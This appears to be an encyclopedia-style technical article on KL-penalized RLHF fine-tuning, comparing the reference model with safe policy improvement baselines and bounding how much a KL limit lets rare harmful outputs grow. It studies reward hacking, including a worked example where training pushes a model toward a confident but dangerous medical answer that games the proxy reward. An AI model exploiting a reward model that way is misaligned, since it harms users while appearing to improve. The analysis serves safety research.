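# The reference model in KL-regularized language model fine-tuning as a trusted baseline policy

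## Fine-tuning a language model while penalizing distance from a reference model

KL-regularized fine-tuning trains a language model to score highly on a learned measure of quality while penalizing it for moving away from an earlier, frozen version of itself, called the reference model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Fine-tuning with this penalty is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of techniques that turned text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to restrain such training as of 2026.

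A language model assigns probabilities to continuations of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions and receives numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are whole responses.

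The reward in RLHF is the output of a trained model, so it is only a proxy for the true reward, the quality that people actually want. A policy can learn to produce bad responses that earn a high proxy reward. Researchers often present the reference model as protection against this. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for example, describes it as a safeguard against drifting too far from human-aligned behavior. Whether the penalty ensures that the trained model is no worse than the reference depends on what exactly the penalty does.

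### The three stages of training

The usual recipe goes back to InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI from the text predictor GPT-3 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write and judge responses.

Supervised fine-tuning came first. The contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already answers questions and follows instructions. In what follows, it is usually the reference model, π_ref.

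Next the researchers trained a reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, across some 33,000 prompts, and most of the responses came from supervised models. The reward model started as a supervised model with its last layer removed, and it learned to return a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The common way of fitting such a model, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

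$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

A response whose reward is one unit higher than another's is thus preferred in about 73% of comparisons. Only the difference in reward affects this probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. Reward models predicted people's choices about as well as disagreement between people allowed. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, the models predicted the choices of contractors who had not supplied their training data 69.6% of the time, while contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of how well the models predict choices between responses unlike the ones the contractors compared.

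The next stage was reinforcement learning, which used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy started as a copy of the supervised model. It generated a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the policy in small steps to make high-scoring responses more probable. The KL penalty applies at this stage. Training recipes have since added many more rounds, as Lambert recounts, and the reference model in a later round can be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

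### The objective and its exact solution

Training in the last stage tries to maximize expected proxy reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where π is the new policy and β, the penalty weight, sets how much a unit of divergence costs. For a single prompt the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

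and the objective averages it over prompts. The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio: how many times likelier the new model makes a response than the reference does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. A model that dropped half of the reference's probability mass and doubled the rest would sit at log 2, or 0.69 nats.

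KL divergence is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two models changes its value. The penalty is averaged over the new model's outputs, so it is large where the new model often produces responses that are improbable under the reference model, and small where the new model merely stops producing responses that are probable under the reference model. In practice, the training code samples a response from the new model, computes its log-probability under both models, and takes the difference.

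The objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}.$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not sum to one. Let Z be their sum, and define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

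Substituting this into the previous line gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z.$$

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy is π\*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* to fit the policy directly to human comparisons without a separate reward model, so the same solution describes the target of training with or without one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier. In that derivation, r(y) − β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every response at the optimum, so each response gains probability until the penalty offsets its advantage in reward.

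When β is very large, the resulting policy is essentially the reference model, and when β is near zero, it puts almost all probability on the highest-scoring response that the reference could produce. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, but this excludes very little because language models give nearly every string some probability. Because the reward is exponentiated, a large enough error in the proxy can outweigh a very small reference probability.

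The reference model is itself a candidate policy with a penalty of zero, so the optimal policy must score at least as high on the objective. Its expected proxy reward therefore exceeds the reference's by at least β times its divergence from the reference. This means exact optimization can never reduce expected proxy reward below the reference's. The guarantee does not extend to true reward, which does not appear in the formula.

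Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In this interpretation, a smaller β means treating the reward model as stronger evidence.

### Where the penalty came from

The penalty predates its use with human feedback. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, worked with networks that generate melodies and molecules. A network trained on existing tunes wrote music that lacked structure, which a reward based on rules of music theory could provide. But hand-made rewards were incomplete, and earlier methods had let reinforcement learning overwrite what the network had learned from data. They therefore kept a fixed copy of the trained network and penalized KL divergence from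 it. They took the idea from KL control, in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* already gives the two reasons for the penalty that later papers repeat: it preserves what the model has learned, and the reward can't be fully trusted.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the penalty to rewards learned from people's choices, using a version of GPT-2 as the model. The penalty kept the outputs varied and kept the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In the experiments on writing style, labelers judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment.

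A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave only the first two of these reasons, variety and staying close to the kind of output the reward model had seen. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues gave only one reason, limiting overoptimization, which is the stage of training when proxy reward still rises while true reward falls.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a faulty proxy reward can move the policy without correcting the proxy. The paper also notes that some large-scale training now succeeds without the penalty.

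### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a model about the safe dose of a medicine, and the model has only three possible responses. The good one is correct and clear. The mediocre one is correct but vague. The exploit is long, confident and well formatted, but it gives a dangerous dose. The reward model has learned to give higher scores to confident, well-formatted responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
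|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.700 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.299 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 3 | −2 |

The optimal policy at β = 0.5 is found by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/0.5) and dividing by the sum of the products. The multipliers are about 7.4 for the good response, 2.7 for the mediocre one and 403 for the exploit. The products are 5.17, 0.81 and 0.40, which sum to 6.39, so the exploit gets 0.40/6.39, or 6.3% of the probability. The same calculation at other penalty weights gives the following.

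| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of good | 70.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 18.8% |
| Probability of mediocre | 29.9% | 20.4% | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| Probability of exploit | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.3% | 80.1% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 5.1 |
| Expected proxy reward | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 2.60 |
| Expected true reward | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.75 | −1.41 |

With a strong penalty, β = 1, the method works as intended. The good response becomes more likely relative to the mediocre one, and true reward rises a little. At β = 0.5, true reward falls below the reference's. Someone reading a handful of samples might well miss this, because the good response is more common than before and the exploit appears in only about one in sixteen responses, though that is 63 times as often as under the reference. This increase adds little to the divergence, because the logarithm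 of that ratio is only about 4.1 and is multiplied by the exploit's probability, 0.063.

Halving β again squares every multiplier. The exploit's multiplier rises to about 163,000, and the exploit dominates the model's outputs. The divergence of 5.1 nats is below both of the levels at which Ziegler and colleagues deliberately held theirs, so it doesn't by itself show that the penalty failed to keep the model close to the reference. Proxy reward, the only reward that training measures, rises from each column to the next.

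This example uses invented numbers, so it shows only that the objective permits such an outcome. Experiments have to measure how often real reward models err this badly. In one experiment, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar exploitation of the reward at four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, and with no penalty.

### The safety argument in four premises

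Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) express the intuition behind the penalty in their title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They write that if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the reference model, the penalty ensures that it stays very unlikely. They then argue that this assurance can fail when the reference model only imitates the people whose conduct we have reason to trust. The full argument that the penalty makes the result safe needs four premises.

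1. The reference model is acceptably safe. A penalty that holds the new model near a harmful reference preserves the harm. The usual ground for this premise is that the reference learned from responses that people wrote or approved.

2. Training keeps the new model near the reference. The objective supports this directly: at the exact optimum, the divergence cannot exceed the gain in proxy reward divided by β. How near that is depends on β and on how large a reward the proxy can be made to pay.

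3. Nearness in KL divergence means similar harm. This is the step that Cohen and colleagues describe, from rare under the reference to rare under the new model. In the example, the policy at β = 0.5 is near by most standards, and it produces the dangerous response 63 times as often.

4. Near the reference, higher proxy reward means higher true reward. Rafailov and colleagues rely on this when they say that the penalty keeps the model from straying too far from the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. The reward model learned mostly from the supervised model's responses, so its scores should be most reliable for responses of that kind. The exploit is a response that the reference can produce but almost never does, and labelers comparing a few samples per prompt would seldom have met it.

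The first three premises are meant to limit harm, and the fourth to make the change an improvement. Together they are meant to support the conclusion that the new model is no worse than the reference. InstructGPT fits that conclusion on average, since labelers preferred its responses to those of the supervised baseline about 73% of the time. But an average preference can hide losses on particular tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with the penalty left the model behind GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, a loss they greatly reduced by mixing in further training on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on. A good average in one training run is also weaker than a guarantee. Research on safe policy improvement, a branch of reinforcement learning, seeks a guarantee that, with a stated probability, the new policy will fall below its baseline by no more than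 a stated margin.

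## What safe policy improvement guarantees about a baseline

Safe policy improvement applies when a learner has a fixed record of past decisions and no chance to experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives crop management and clinical tests as examples. A treatment's outcome may take years to appear, so a bad new policy could do damage for a long time before anyone noticed. The decisions in the record were made by an existing policy, called the baseline. The task is to learn a better policy from that record while limiting the risk of producing a worse one.

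### The guarantee

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s and the policy picks an action a. The environment then pays a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy's return is the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value, for a discount factor γ below 1. Write ρ(π, M) for the return of policy π in environment M, M\* for the true environment and π_b for the baseline. A method guarantees safe policy improvement if the policy π that it learns satisfies

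$$\mathbb{P}\big(\rho(\pi,M^*)\;\ge\;\rho(\pi_b,M^*)-\zeta\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

Here ζ is the tolerated loss and δ is the tolerated probability, over random draws of the dataset, of a larger loss. Suppose the baseline collected many separate datasets and the method learned a policy from each. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at most about 5% of those policies would have a true return more than 0.1 below the baseline's.

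The guarantee is relative to the baseline, so a method can satisfy it by reproducing a bad one. It also concerns expected return, so the new policy can do worse than the baseline in some states if it makes up the loss in others. Fine-tuning a language model on whole responses fits the definition as a one-step problem.

### Comparing both policies in the same environment

The learner does not know M\*, but the data narrow it down. If the record contains N(s, a) visits to a state-action pair, the observed frequencies of the next states estimate the true transition probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute errors in these estimates add up to no more than

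$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\log\frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

for every pair at once, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The environments that stay within these errors form a set Ξ, which contains the true environment with the same probability. A policy that matches the baseline everywhere in Ξ therefore very probably matches it in reality.

A cautious learner could demand that the new policy's worst return over Ξ exceed the baseline's best return. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, showed how much this test can waste. In their example, both policies pass through a state with an uncertain outcome that shifts both returns up or down together. The new policy's return is either −9 or 11, and the baseline's is −10 or 10. The new policy is better by 1 in both cases, but the test compares −9 with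 10 and rejects it. Petrik and colleagues proposed evaluating the two policies in the same environment each time:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M\in\Xi}\;\big[\rho(\pi,M)-\rho(\pi_b,M)\big].$$

Robust baseline regret is how far a policy falls short of the baseline in the environment in Ξ where it compares worst, and this formula minimizes it. The baseline's own regret is zero, so the minimizing policy has regret of at most zero and performs at least as well as the baseline whenever Ξ contains the true environment. Sometimes only a random choice of action guarantees an improvement. If one action gains 1 in one possible environment and nothing in another, and a second action does the reverse, neither guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of one half.

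Petrik and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every instance would also solve a large class of other difficult problems. Even finding the environment where a given policy does worst relative to the baseline is NP-hard. One can find a single policy's lowest return by picking the worst transitions for each state-action pair separately, but this doesn't work for the difference between two policies' returns, because transitions that hurt the new policy may hurt the baseline more.

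The problem becomes tractable if the learner knows exactly what follows each of the baseline's actions, and Petrik and colleagues proposed an approximate algorithm that assumes this. Laroche and colleagues objected that if the baseline gives every available action some probability, the assumption removes all uncertainty and the algorithm becomes ordinary learning. A language model is such a baseline, since it gives nearly every response some probability.

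### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues proposed an alternative, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which has five steps and runs about as fast as ordinary learning.

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data, and estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from what followed. Call the estimated environment M̂.
2. Mark as rare every pair with a count below a threshold N∧.
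3. Give each rare action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
4. In each state, add up the baseline's probabilities for the remaining actions, and give the whole sum to whichever of them has the highest estimated value, meaning the return expected after taking it.
5. Recalculate the values under the new policy, and repeat from step 4 until the policy stops changing.

In a state where every action is rare, SPIBB leaves the baseline's behavior unchanged. Laroche and colleagues also tested a looser variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. For example, say the baseline gives four actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, their estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the first and last are rare. SPIBB changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0, 0.7 and 0.2. The variant moves the first action's probability to the third, which gives 0, 0, 0.8 and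 0.2. The variant did better than SPIBB in most of their experiments, but it has no proof of safety.

For SPIBB itself, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy's return falls below the baseline's by no more than

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big[\rho(\pi,\hat M)-\rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\big].$$

The square root bounds the estimation error for the pairs that SPIBB is allowed to change, and halving it takes four times as many visits. The term 2^|S| appears because the bound must hold for every possible set of next states, and it makes the required count grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. V_max is the largest absolute value a return can have. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of steps over which errors build up, which is 20 when γ = 0.95. An error of ε in the estimates can shift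 a policy's apparent return by 2εV_max/(1 − γ), and the factor of 4 allows for this shift in both policies. The term in brackets is the new policy's improvement in the estimated environment, which offsets the error. If it is large enough, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain.

Rare pairs do not appear in the bound because the new policy follows the baseline on them, so the proof can merge a run of rare actions into the outcome of the well-tested action before it. The data contain these merged outcomes, provided that the baseline collected the data.

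### The same data under a KL penalty

A one-step example with a single state and three actions shows how this differs from penalizing KL divergence. Rewards are between 0 and 1. The third action has far fewer recorded outcomes than expected from its baseline probability, as could happen if most of its records were lost at random.

| Action | Baseline probability | Recorded outcomes | Average observed reward | SPIBB, threshold 50 | KL penalty, β = 0.05 |
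|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 500 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Second | 0.3 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.010 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.988 |

SPIBB leaves 0.2 on the third action and puts the other 0.8 on the second. The third action contributes the same reward as before, so the change in true reward is half of the second action's true reward minus the first's, or about 0.05 as estimated from the observed averages. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, puts one average within 0.09 of its true value and the other within 0.07, with 95% confidence that both hold. In the worst case within those limits, SPIBB's policy earns about 0.03 less than the baseline.

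Under the KL penalty, the third action's multiplier, exp(r/0.05), is about 148 times the second's and 1,097 times the first's, so the third action gets almost all the probability. This change raises the estimated reward by 0.25, while the penalty subtracts 0.08 from the objective. But the estimate is based on two observations. If the third action's true reward is below about 0.64, the new policy is worse than the baseline. If it is 0.2, the new policy's expected reward is 0.21, compared with 0.55 for the baseline and 0.60 for the SPIBB policy.

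The KL calculation does not use the number of observations, so two hundred thousand outcomes averaging 0.95 would give the same policy as two. A larger β limits the shift toward the third action, but it also limits well-supported changes. At β = 1, the third action gets about 25%, and the second stays at 30% despite its 300 outcomes.

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, draw this distinction between their own method, Soft-SPIBB, and algorithms that keep a new policy close to an old one, such as proximal policy optimization. Soft-SPIBB replaces the threshold with a budget for each state:

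$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\;\le\;\epsilon.$$

The uncertainty e(s, a) is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so the same change in probability uses more of the budget when the action has less data. In the example, moving probability from the first action to the third uses about seven times as much of the budget as moving the same amount to the second. The policy can still move a small amount of probability to a poorly tested action, which SPIBB forbids.

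Nadjahi and colleagues presented Soft-SPIBB as provably safe, but Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found that the main proof relies on a false assumption. The assumption is that the next state-action pair is, on average, not much more uncertain than the current one. This can fail when a state leads to n final states with equal probability, because the visits to the first state are divided among the final states, making their average uncertainty at least √n times as large. If γ is above about 0.71, two final states are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by also requiring the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline in every state, according to the returns observed in the data, and then proved a bound on the loss.

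Both methods restrict which policies the learner can choose. Other methods instead lower the estimated value of uncertain actions. Pessimistic preference learning extends this approach to human comparisons. In tests by Scholl and colleagues, lowering values tended to give better average results, while restricting policies gave better results in the worst runs.

### How much data the guarantee takes

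The bounds above are valid but very loose. Building on a theorem of Petrik and colleagues, Laroche and colleagues give a count that makes even ordinary learning safe, with no copying of the baseline, if every state-action pair reaches it:

$$N(s,a)\;\ge\;\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

For an environment with 25 states and 4 actions, γ = 0.95, returns scaled to a maximum of 1, a tolerated loss of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%, the fraction is 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6. Each state-action pair therefore needs about 8.2 million visits, and the 100 pairs together need at least 820 million.

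SPIBB removes the requirement that every state-action pair reach the count. But Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) point out in *More for Less* that SPIBB's theorem has a larger constant. Without counting any estimated improvement, the threshold is four times as high, at about 33 million visits for each pair that the policy changes. Wienhöft and colleagues tightened the bound by treating each transition as a series of two-way choices, which makes the count grow with the logarithm of the number of states. For an environment with 100 states, they still needed over 10 million samples per pair, which they describe as infeasible in practice.

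Scholl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Wet Chicken, a 25-state task in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. Even with a tolerated loss of 8, against a baseline return of about 30, SPIBB's threshold would be close to two million visits per state-action pair. They left SPIBB out of that test because it would only have reproduced the baseline. Their repaired version of Soft-SPIBB, given a million steps of data, guaranteed a return of 21.5 when the baseline's was 29.5. Its actual return averaged 32.1 over the worst 1% of runs, so the method was much safer than its guarantee could establish.

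Researchers therefore usually choose the threshold by experiment. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB in a five-by-five grid where an agent tries to reach the opposite corner and moves in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline's return was 0.4, and the best possible return was 0.6. They generated datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, each a complete path from start to goal, and repeated the experiment 100,000 times. To judge safety, they averaged the results of the worst 1% of repetitions.

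Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and the learned policies relied on those lucky outcomes. SPIBB's worst runs matched or beat the baseline, except for slight losses with a low threshold and only 10 trajectories. With a threshold of 20, it remained safe and came close to the best possible return on large datasets. These results are good evidence for the copying rule, but the theorem does not explain them, because its 95% confidence bound on the loss at that threshold is more than 100 in a task where no return can exceed 1.

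Laroche and colleagues then generated random environments with 50 states and 4 actions. When the baseline's performance was 90% of the way from a random policy's to an optimal one's, SPIBB and its variant were the only methods whose worst runs they judged safe, with small losses of the kind the margin ζ permits. When the baseline was only 10% of the way there, ordinary learning was also safe, and SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets.

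### When the baseline is itself an estimate

SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities in order to copy them. When people made the decisions, as in medicine, the record contains their actions but no such probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them by how often each action occurs in each state. They then split the comparison with the true baseline into two parts: how the new policy compares with the estimated baseline, and how the estimated baseline compares with the true one. An existing guarantee covers the first part. For the second, they add an error term to the margin:

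$$\hat\zeta=\zeta+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}}.$$

R_max is the largest possible single reward and N is the number of trajectories. The probability of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ is a further allowance for errors in estimating the baseline. The number of trajectories matters more than the number of steps because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other. For the 25-state environment, with single rewards of at most 1 and δ′ = 0.025, reducing the extra term to 0.1 takes about 25 million trajectories.

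No choice of threshold can remove this term, because a policy that copies the estimate perfectly also copies its errors. Simão and colleagues note that if the term could be removed, one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to improve on that policy.

They measured the effect of estimating the baseline in a simulated helicopter task, using a neural network trained to imitate the baseline's actions. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average, while the imitation scored 1.47 when trained on 3,000 recorded steps and 1.88 when trained on 10,000. The table shows how often SPIBB's policy beat the true baseline's average score, over 1,000 datasets of each size.

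| Baseline that SPIBB copied | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| Neural-network imitation | 58.2% | 97.3% |

SPIBB largely compensated for the imitation's weakness when data were plentiful, but with less data its chance of beating the true baseline was not much above 50%.

A supervised fine-tuned language model also imitates people. If the baseline is the reference model, it doesn't need to be estimated, because its probabilities are known exactly. But if the baseline is the people the model imitates, a guarantee relative to the reference model doesn't account for the model's error in imitating them.

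### What KL-penalized fine-tuning supplies

In safe policy improvement, the data contain rewards from the true environment, so errors in the estimated rewards come from having too few observations and shrink with more data. A learned reward model can be biased, and using it to score more responses does not correct the bias.

Counting visits would not transfer directly to language models either, because long responses almost never repeat. SPIBB would treat every response as rare and return the reference model unchanged. In the helicopter task, where exact states also seldom repeat, the researchers counted similar states instead, but this lost the formal guarantee. A comparable method for text would need a reliable way to tell when two responses are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to the other. Another approach is to test the finished policy by importance weighting, which reweights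 recorded outcomes to estimate the policy's return.

| What the guarantee requires | What KL-penalized fine-tuning supplies |
|---|---|
| A known baseline that collected the data | The reference model's exact probabilities, but the reward model's training data often come partly from other models |
| Observed true reward | A proxy reward, learned from human comparisons |
| An estimate of uncertainty for each action | None: the penalty depends on the two models' probabilities, whatever the amount of evidence behind a reward |
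| A rule for falling back on the baseline where evidence is thin | A pull toward the reference with the same β everywhere, which a high enough proxy reward can outweigh |
| A stated margin ζ and confidence 1 − δ | A penalty weight β, which determines neither |

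## How much harm a limit on KL divergence allows

The third premise of the safety argument is that a new model close to the reference in KL divergence does about as much harm as the reference does. Part of this premise can be proved mathematically, because a limit on the divergence also limits the probability of every possible event. This limit is tight enough to be useful for common events, but it allows enormous increases in the probability of rare events, which include most catastrophic ones.

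### How far a rare event can grow

Take any set of responses, such as all those that recommend a dangerous dose, and call it the event. The reference produces a response in this set with probability p, and the new model does so with probability q. Recording only whether the event occurred discards information about the response, and discarding information never increases a KL divergence, a fact called the data-processing inequality. If the divergence between the two models is at most B, then

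$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;B.$$

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins. It grows as q rises above p, so the largest permitted q makes the left side equal to B. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same inequality in the other direction, to work out how far a model must move from the reference to reliably solve a math problem that the reference seldom solves.

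| Divergence limit B (nats) | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |

When q is small, the limit is roughly B/log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million event, log(1/p) is 13.8, so the estim

gives 0.7%, 7.2% and 72% for divergences of 0.1, 1 and 10 nats, a little below the exact figures. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of p, rarity under the reference gives little protection. At 1 nat, a one-in-a-million event can reach 9.5%, and a one-in-a-billion event can still reach 5.9%. At 6 nats, where Ziegler and colleagues held their model for vivid description, a one-in-a-million event can reach 48%.

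A policy can reach these limits by producing the event with probability q and keeping the reference's proportions among the responses within the event and among those outside it. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models on their own safe responses, includes a proof for the case q = 1. Confining a model to a set of responses requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/p), and keeping the reference's proportions within the set achieves that minimum. The formula is the same whether the set contains the safe responses or the harmful ones.

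A policy of this shape is optimal under the training objective if the proxy reward gives the event a bonus R and scores all other responses equally. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the event by exp(R/β). Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 9.5% means multiplying its odds by about 105,000, which requires a bonus of only 0.58 at β = 0.05. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer a response that scores 0.58 higher in 64% of comparisons, so a fairly modest error in the reward model is enough to cause this increase.

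The bound also requires a value for p, which is hard to measure when the event is rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an event with probability p occurs about once in 1/p samples, so confirming that something happens once in a million responses takes millions of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, and notes that developers now deploy models to hundreds of millions of users. Over 100 million responses, a one-in-a-million event occurs about 100 times. If its probability rose to 1.2%, the most that a KL limit of 0.1 nats allows, it would occur about 1.2 million times.

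### Pinsker's inequality

A better-known bound, Pinsker's inequality, leaves p out altogether:

$$|q-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{B/2}.$$

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to show that average harm under a fine-tuned model differs from average harm under the reference by at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. At 0.1 nats, this bound allows a change of 22 percentage points. It is nearly exact for an event that the reference produces half the time, where it allows a probability of up to 72.4% and the true limit is 72.0%. For a one-in-a-million event, the bound is about 19 times the true limit. Above 2 nats, it allows any probability.

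Under either bound, a small divergence does not guarantee a small change in harm. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a harmful event becomes at most one percentage point more common only if the divergence is below 0.0002 nats. The exact bound allows a larger divergence if the event is known to be rare. For an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, a limit of 0.08 nats keeps q below 1%, but 1% is still ten thousand times the reference's rate.

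### Capping the likelihood ratio

A direct limit on the likelihood ratio controls rare events far better than a KL limit does. If the new model may make no response more than 10 times as likely as the reference does, adding up the responses in the event gives q ≤ 10p, so a one-in-a-million event stays at or below one in 100,000. A KL limit would have to be about 0.000014 nats to guarantee the same. It is much weaker because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the new model's responses. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make a similar point in *Correlated Proxies*, arguing for χ² divergence, which penalizes large ratios much more heavily.

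Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a decision rule called quantilization on a cap of this kind. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the possible actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up 10% of the reference's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. No action becomes more than 10 times as likely as it was under the reference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times the expected harm from the reference, however badly the proxy ranks the actions.

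A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from its reference. An arbitrary policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of an event from one in a million under the reference to 20%, while the quantilizer could raise it to at most 0.001%. Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference can therefore differ by a factor of 20,000 in how likely they are to cause a particular harm.

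*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that the guarantee assumes the true reward equals the proxy reward plus a hidden part that is never positive and averages at least −k under the reference. A quantilizer that keeps a fraction f of the reference's probability makes each action at most 1/f times as likely as the reference does, so its average loss from the hidden part is at most k/f. Taylor proved that no policy that makes some action 1/f times as likely can guarantee a smaller loss, because all of the loss might lie on the action whose probability rose most.

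The guarantee fails if the hidden part has no upper limit. The reference's average might then look acceptable only because rare successes, which the proxy misses, balance rare disasters, and a quantilizer could discard the successes and keep the disasters. Carey shows that in this case only exact imitation of the reference has a guarantee.

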